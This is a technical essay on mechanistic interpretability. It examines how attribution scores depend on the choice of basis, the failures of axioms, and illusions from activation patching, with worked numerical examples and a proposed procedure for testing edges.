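Integrated gradients evaluates the network at the same activations in every basis because a linear change of basis keeps its path straight. The average gradient $\bar g$ along that path therefore transforms like any other gradient. The Shapley value's evaluation points do depend on the basis, because they are the corners of a box whose edges run along the axes, and rotating the basis changes the box.

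*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which looks for features with few connections between layers, uses integrated gradients partly because the method is consistent under changes of coordinates. The individual scores still depend on the basis, however. The score of coordinate $k$ is $\delta_k\bar g_k$, where $\delta = x - x'$ and $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged along the path from $x'$ to $x$. Multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate is the only step that requires a basis.

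A nonlinear change of coordinates can change integrated gradients scores, because a straight path in the new coordinates is usually curved in the old ones. Suppose the output is $h_1h_2$ and both activations rise from 0 to 1 along a straight path, so that integrated gradients gives each a score of ½. If we replace $h_1$ with its square root $u$, the output becomes $u^2h_2$, and a straight path in the new coordinates gives $u$ a score of ⅔ and $h_2$ a score of ⅓. The Shapley values stay at ½ because they use only the two end values of each coordinate. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, proved that Shapley values that divide up explained variance also stay the same under any invertible change to each variable separately, linear or not.

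*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) also scores hidden units along a curved path, which the earlier layers produce from a straight path between two inputs. Suppose an input $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the hidden units are $h_1 = t$ and $h_2 = t^2$, and the output is $h_1h_2$. Along this curve, $h_1$ gets ⅓ of the output and $h_2$ gets ⅔, while a straight path between the same hidden endpoints would give each ½.

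This matters for the edge scores of Hanna and colleagues, who average the gradient over blends of two prompts' token embeddings. They then multiply this average by the whole change in an activation, instead of multiplying the gradient at each point along the curve by the small change there. In the example, the scores would be ⅓ and ½, which sum to ⅚ of the total.

### Only the total survives every linear change

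No attribution method can satisfy adding up, dummy, symmetry and linear invariance together. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise from 0 to 1, and let the output be $x_1$. The dummy axiom gives $x_2$ a score of 0 because the output doesn't depend on it. The scores must add up to the change in output, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1.

We can also describe the same activations by $u_1 = x_2$ and $u_2 = 2x_1 - x_2$. These also rise from 0 to 1, and the output is $(u_1+u_2)/2$. Symmetry and adding up then require scores of ½ and ½, which aren't a reordering of 1 and 0. This conflict arises for any method that satisfies the three axioms.

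Giving up some of these axioms wouldn't help much. Suppose a rule $R$ uses only the activation change $\delta$ and the average gradient $\bar g$, and gives the same result in every basis:

$$R(A\delta,\, A^{-\top}\bar g) = R(\delta, \bar g) \quad \text{for every invertible } A.$$

As shown earlier, an invertible matrix can turn any pair of nonzero vectors $\delta$ and $\bar g$ into any other pair with the same total, $\bar g^{\top}\delta$. The rule must give the same result for all pairs with the same total, so its result can depend only on that total. For example, it could divide the total equally among the coordinates, but it couldn't show that one coordinate mattered more than another on this prompt.

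The argument assumes that the layer has at least two dimensions and that neither vector is zero. It also assumes that the rule uses no other information, such as second derivatives, other prompts or a list of directions the analyst cares about.

Specifying a direction $e$ along which to measure the activation isn't enough, because a part's share also depends on the direction $d$ in which the activation moves when only that part changes. The rule therefore needs both. The score

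$$(e^{\top}\delta)(\bar g^{\top}d)$$

is then the same in every basis. A dictionary feature has both directions, one from its encoder and one from its decoder, which is why its score survives a change of stream coordinates. The score still depends on the dictionary.

### What can an analyst report instead?

We could require scores to be consistent only when we shift, rescale or reorder the coordinates. All three methods in the table meet this weaker requirement. The restriction is reasonable for MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity rules out mixing them. It doesn't help in the residual stream unless the analyst has some other reason to prefer one basis.

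If we allow rotations as well but no stretching of the rotated axes, we have fixed a metric, which is a way to measure the length of an activation. We can then describe a connection by its singular values, which measure how much it amplifies activations along certain perpendicular directions. But these values depend on the metric. Suppose a connection doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Its singular values are 2 and 1. If we stretch the first source axis tenfold, they become 0.2 and 1, so the connection now appears to amplify the first coordinate less than the second.

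A method can derive the metric from the data, as in the interaction basis described earlier. If two of its eigenvalues are equal, the method determines the subspace they share but not the axes within it. For linear layers, the method also reduces each connection to separate one-to-one channels. However, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that a variant gave sparse, interpretable results in toy models but was much less useful in language models.

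Using many prompts also gives an attribution rule more basis-independent information. For a single prompt, the matrix $\delta\bar g^{\top}$ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals the total attribution. The average of this matrix over many prompts usually has several nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same in every basis and sum to the average total. However, these eigenvalues can be complex, and they correspond to the matrix's eigenvectors rather than to the analyst's original neurons or features.

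Analysts can also score whole subspaces, which removes the dependence on the axes inside each one. If $P$ projects onto a subspace, that subspace's score is $\bar g^{\top}P\delta$. The analyst still has to choose the subspaces, as with the groups in the Owen value, and the score of one depends on the others. For example, if the output is $3x_1+x_2$ and both inputs rise by 1, the $x_1$ axis scores 3 when the other subspace is the $x_2$ axis, but 0 when the other subspace is the diagonal, because the whole change lies along the diagonal.

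The last option is to report the range of scores over all the bases that we consider admissible. If these include every rotation, the score of a single direction can take any value in the range

$$\frac{\bar g^{\top}\delta \pm \lVert\bar g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{2}.$$

This range can be too wide to be useful. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.05, and the product of their lengths is 100, the total is 5 but the range runs from −47.5 to 52.5. Using only dictionaries from several training runs would probably give a narrower range, but would leave out bases that the training method never finds.

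### Basis-independent quantities of attention heads

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists properties of attention heads that don't depend on the coordinates inside the head, including the product of the query and key weights and the product of the value and output weights. For the residual stream, it proposes the table of dot products between token vectors, which a rotation doesn't change. The paper is mathematical and has no experiments.

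Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives a single number from the query and key weights. With rotary position embeddings, the matrix that determines a head's attention scores depends on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens. If $G(\Delta)$ is this matrix, the number is

$$\rho = \operatorname{average}_{\Delta}\; \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert_F^2},$$

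where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and the distances are powers of two up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's attention scores are the same at all these distances. A high $\rho$ means only that distance can affect the scores, since the calculation uses no text.

Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head. An induction head continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier copy of the current token and copying what came after it. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The ten strongest induction heads were among the lowest 7% of heads by $\rho$ in TinyLlama, but were spread over the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B, the largest model. The weights alone therefore give a useful list of candidates, though the list can be long.

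A practical test was less convincing. Bento used $\rho$ to choose where to apply YaRN, a method that adjusts position embeddings so that a model can read longer texts. On short texts, applying it to all of Mistral-7B's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37. Applying it only to the half with the highest $\rho$ raised perplexity to 12.92. But changing only half the heads might do less damage whichever half we choose, and the test didn't include texts beyond the model's original limit.

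Computing $\rho$ by summing squared entries fixes a metric on the residual stream, so rotating the stream leaves $\rho$ unchanged, but stretching an axis can change it. Folding the normalisation layer's learned gains into the query and key weights can therefore change $\rho$. Bento also notes that adding the same amount to all of one token's attention scores can change $\rho$ without changing that token's attention pattern. Because $\rho$ describes what a head can do, it can't replace a score for what the head contributed on a particular prompt.

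### Do axioms justify an attribution method?

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find a satisfactory experiment for evaluating attribution methods. If removing the highest-scoring pixels barely changes a prediction, the explanation may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. None of the tests they considered could distinguish between these possibilities.

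The axioms themselves are open to dispute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* objects to additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, because the sum of two games has no clear meaning. The paper quotes a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". This objection seems weaker for circuits, because the metric is often the difference between two logits, and linearity lets us score each logit separately and subtract.

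The paper's objection to using the scores to predict interventions is more serious. Its example is a function that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If absent features take random values, every feature gets the same Shapley value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a score of ½. But raising the second feature by 0.1 adds 1 to the output, while raising the first by 0.1 adds only 0.01.

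Requiring every method's scores to sum to the total is also questionable. If a score is meant to measure the effect of removing one part, there is no reason to expect this, as AND and OR gates show. Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that researchers should report choices such as the reference and the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best method exists, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

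Testing an attribution method against axioms can reveal that its scores depend on something irrelevant, such as the units, but a method that satisfies the axioms may still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Attribution patching passes six of the eight tests in the table, including implementation invariance, which RelP fails. Yet for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores agreed with activation patching far better than attribution patching's did.

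## Can experiments show which basis the network itself uses?

Axioms can't pick out a single basis, so researchers look for evidence in the network itself. They mostly use four kinds: a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, a sparse circuit, an intervention that changes the output as predicted, and the recovery of a known mechanism in a toy network. Each can count against some bases, but even all four together usually leave several bases possible.

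### Architecture and sparsity

The firmest evidence comes from the architecture, which makes neurons a privileged basis for one step of the MLP's computation. However, a concept can still be spread over many neurons, and the architecture doesn't give the residual stream a privileged basis.

Sparsity is a more widely applicable criterion, and comparisons of circuit size between neurons and learned features rely on it. A smaller circuit is easier to read, but on a single prompt, a basis of singular vectors can make any connection between two layers sparse, to a first approximation. Sparsity is therefore evidence about which basis the network uses only if the same directions keep the connections sparse across many prompts.

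### Coordinates from activations and gradients

*The Local Interaction Basis*, from the research organisation Apollo Research, looks for directions like these. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each earlier layer it does the following:

1. Centre the activations over a dataset and find their principal components. Drop the components with almost no variance and rescale the others to equal variance.
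2. For every input, calculate how strongly each direction in this layer affects each feature of the next layer.
3. Stack these matrices of derivatives and use their right singular vectors as the new axes.
4. Drop the axes that have almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

Principal component analysis stops after the first step, so it can rank a direction highly because it varies a lot, even if it doesn't affect later layers. The fourth step removes such directions. The method then computes edge weights with integrated gradients and takes their root mean square over the dataset, so that positive and negative values don't cancel.

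The researchers first tested the method on five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so they knew roughly what to look for. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 irrelevant features with principal components and 3 with the new basis, across all five networks. They then removed the smallest edges for as long as accuracy stayed above 99.9%. The new basis needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

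However, the new features were no better overall at isolating single frequencies. In one network, 13 of the top features each represented mostly one frequency, compared with 5 for principal components. In the other four networks, the two methods tied or principal components did slightly better. Grouping the features into modules separated the frequencies well in the simplest network and less clearly in the others.

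The results were clearer for small networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The new basis needed fewer edges at every layer in all five networks. It also had one direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports the interpretation that the direction separates animals from vehicles, although other bases could include the same direction.

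On language models, the method brought no substantial gains. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis with a small increase in loss, and the new basis had only a slight and inconsistent advantage. Its first four directions tracked the token's position, but so did those of the principal components. Most other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new basis was consistently sparser across attention and MLP layers.

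The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store more features than that, no basis in the strict sense can give each feature its own axis. The failure is therefore some evidence for superposition, but it could also have another cause, such as the method's assumption that the same axes work for every prompt. These results show that a method can recover a known mechanism in a toy network and still fail on a language model.

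### Patching a direction can activate an unused pathway

Interventions seem to offer more direct evidence. *Distributed alignment search* learns a direction in activation space. The direction is chosen so that copying an activation's component along it from one prompt to another changes the output in a predicted way. Even if the method succeeds, the network may not store the relevant information along that direction.

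Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The horizontal one differs between two prompts but has no effect on the rest of the network. The vertical one is zero on every normal prompt, but if it changed, the output would equal its value. The source prompt's activation is (1, 0), and the activation we patch is (−1, 0).

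| What we copy from the source | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Vertical coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the output even though copying the whole activation doesn't. The two prompts' activations differ along the horizontal axis, so their components along the diagonal differ too. Copying the diagonal component therefore also shifts the activation along the vertical axis, which activates a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues call the horizontal direction disconnected and the vertical one dormant.

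The same facts look different in the diagonal basis, where both diagonals carry the information and their effects on the output normally cancel. The patch changes only one diagonal, so their effects no longer cancel. We can't tell from the experiment alone which description is right.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the recipient. They trained a direction in the neurons of one MLP to carry information about which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the patch's success didn't depend on anything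 the MLP had learned.

A direction in the residual stream did much better, reducing the preference by 140.7%, which was enough to reverse it on average. Without the part of the direction that the name-mover heads ignore, the reduction was still 127.5%. So the same search method can find both kinds of direction, and telling them apart requires further tests.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so a useful direction may well have a component along them. They also note that the MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov et al. (2023) had argued that a shift of this size from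 a single component is significant, since several such components could switch the answer together.

The reply also applies the removal test to a toy network from the original paper. The hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third unit carries the signal. According to Wu and colleagues, removing the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the direction's effect, so a direction that both sides consider genuine fails the test.

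This figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than a unit vector. If we rescale it to unit length, as a standard patch along a direction requires, it keeps the full effect. But the same is true of (1, 1, 0), which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, because both directions reduce to the only direction that the output reads. So in this network, the rescaled test doesn't reject the genuine direction, but it can't distinguish that direction from the illusory one.

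Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that linear algebra has no preferred basis. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged this for the toy network, where a rotation can give the illusory direction the same role as the genuine one. In a transformer, however, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that the boundaries between components are meaningful because heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much weight we give the architecture, and giving it some weight seems reasonable here.

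### What later experiments found

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalises the problem to hidden pathways, which are units, directions or subcircuits that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour during an intervention. These pathways can be harmless for some purposes, but they undermine claims about how the network normally works.

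Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often a search uses such pathways when they exist. They planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. When the task was choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of a newly trained direction's successes came mostly from the planted pathway for three of the four kinds of pathway. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from below 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

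Checking whether the patched activation looks natural didn't work. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A better test kept later neurons within their range in normal runs with the same output and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It identified most cases in which the pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

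In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring, because the same measure caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range. They also found suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred the search from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of the search's successes on subject-verb agreement relied on out-of-range neurons.

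A more flexible basis makes spurious successes easier to find. In the two-dimensional example, patching along a single unit direction can raise the output by at most 1. With non-orthogonal axes, patching can read the activation along one direction and write along another. If it reads the horizontal coordinate and writes along $(1, k)$, the patched activation is $(1, 2k)$, so we can make the effect as large as we like by increasing $k$.

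In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues found cases like this using coordinates only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They learned a coordinate in Pythia-1B that made the gender of a singular subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so the coordinate had joined a direction that separates the prompts by gender to an unrelated direction that changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues treat the 2023 illusion as a special case. The problem is worse with arbitrary nonlinear coordinates, since they report that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed these can match any network to any algorithm.

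A learned coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B is a more plausible example than the pronoun-like one. It controlled whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. Yet removing the plane that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing a random plane. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but this is still good evidence that the model doesn't normally depend on that plane for carrying.

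Part of the problem is how researchers train the directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to the whole's effect of 0.

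In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned just before the output shifted the model's answer on a film-review task three times as much as replacing the entire prompt did. The usual objective for training such directions rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the prompt, most of this excess disappeared across fourteen models. An unusually large effect is therefore poor evidence for a basis unless we also know the effect of intervening on the whole activation.

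### How many explanations pass the same tests?

In a small enough network, researchers can check every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that treated each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations.

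They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches that included no unnecessary activations, with at least one for each algorithm. Perfect intervention results therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

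As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, though only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

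All these searches assigned steps to sets of neurons, so the explanations were not unique even before anyone rotated the basis. But the circuit search only required circuits to give the right answers. It didn't test them for completeness, which might have ruled out many of the 85. Language models also learn far more tasks at once than these networks, which may leave less room for alternatives. Nobody can check this exhaustively in a language model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why. They also found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

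### Testing whether an edge depends on the basis

These results suggest a test for a more modest claim, that a particular edge holds in every basis we have reason to consider. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claim.** Record the prompts, the reference and the scoring method, along with the encoder and decoder directions of both features. Specify whether the claim is about the edge's sign, rank or size.
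2. **Choose the bases before scoring.** For residual-stream features, include dictionaries trained from different starting points and at least one of a different size. For neurons, the architecture already rules out mixing.
3. **Score the edge again in each basis.** Match features by both directions, and keep the target, prompts and reference fixed, since changing the reference can change the score too. Repeat the scoring on resampled prompts to measure sampling noise.
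4. **Measure the whole.** Copy the entire source activation from one prompt to the other and record how much the target changes. If one feature has a larger effect than this, find out what pushes back.
5. **Remove the edge in the original model.** Use new prompts. Calculate the target without the source feature's contribution, calculate everything else with it, and run the remaining layers on the combined result. Check the output as well as the target, because coefficients that predict features well can still predict outputs badly. Also check whether later neurons stay within their normal ranges.
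6. **Report what held in every basis.** If the edge changes but the total for a group of features doesn't, make the claim about the group.

Here is a hypothetical example. A researcher reports an edge from a "plural subject" feature to a "plural verb" feature, and says that it supplies three quarters of the signal. Between the singular and plural prompts, the source activation changes by (2, 1), and the target reads it along (1.5, 1), so the target rises by 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Three dictionaries divide this total differently:

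| Dictionary | Directions the two features write | "Plural subject" edge | Other edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 3.96 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Third | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The "plural subject" features in the second and third dictionaries each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the one in the first dictionary, in both encoder and decoder directions. If resampling the prompts changes each score by about 0.2, sampling noise can't explain the differences. In the third dictionary, the edge's score is larger than the effect of the whole activation because the other feature reduces that effect by 1.

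The edge is positive and the larger of the two in all three dictionaries, so the researcher can keep that claim if removing the edge also weakens the model's preference for a plural verb. The claim that the edge accounts for three quarters of the signal fails, because its share of the total ranges from 75% to 125% across the dictionaries. The researcher could instead report a total of 4 for the two features and a range of 3 to 5 for the edge.
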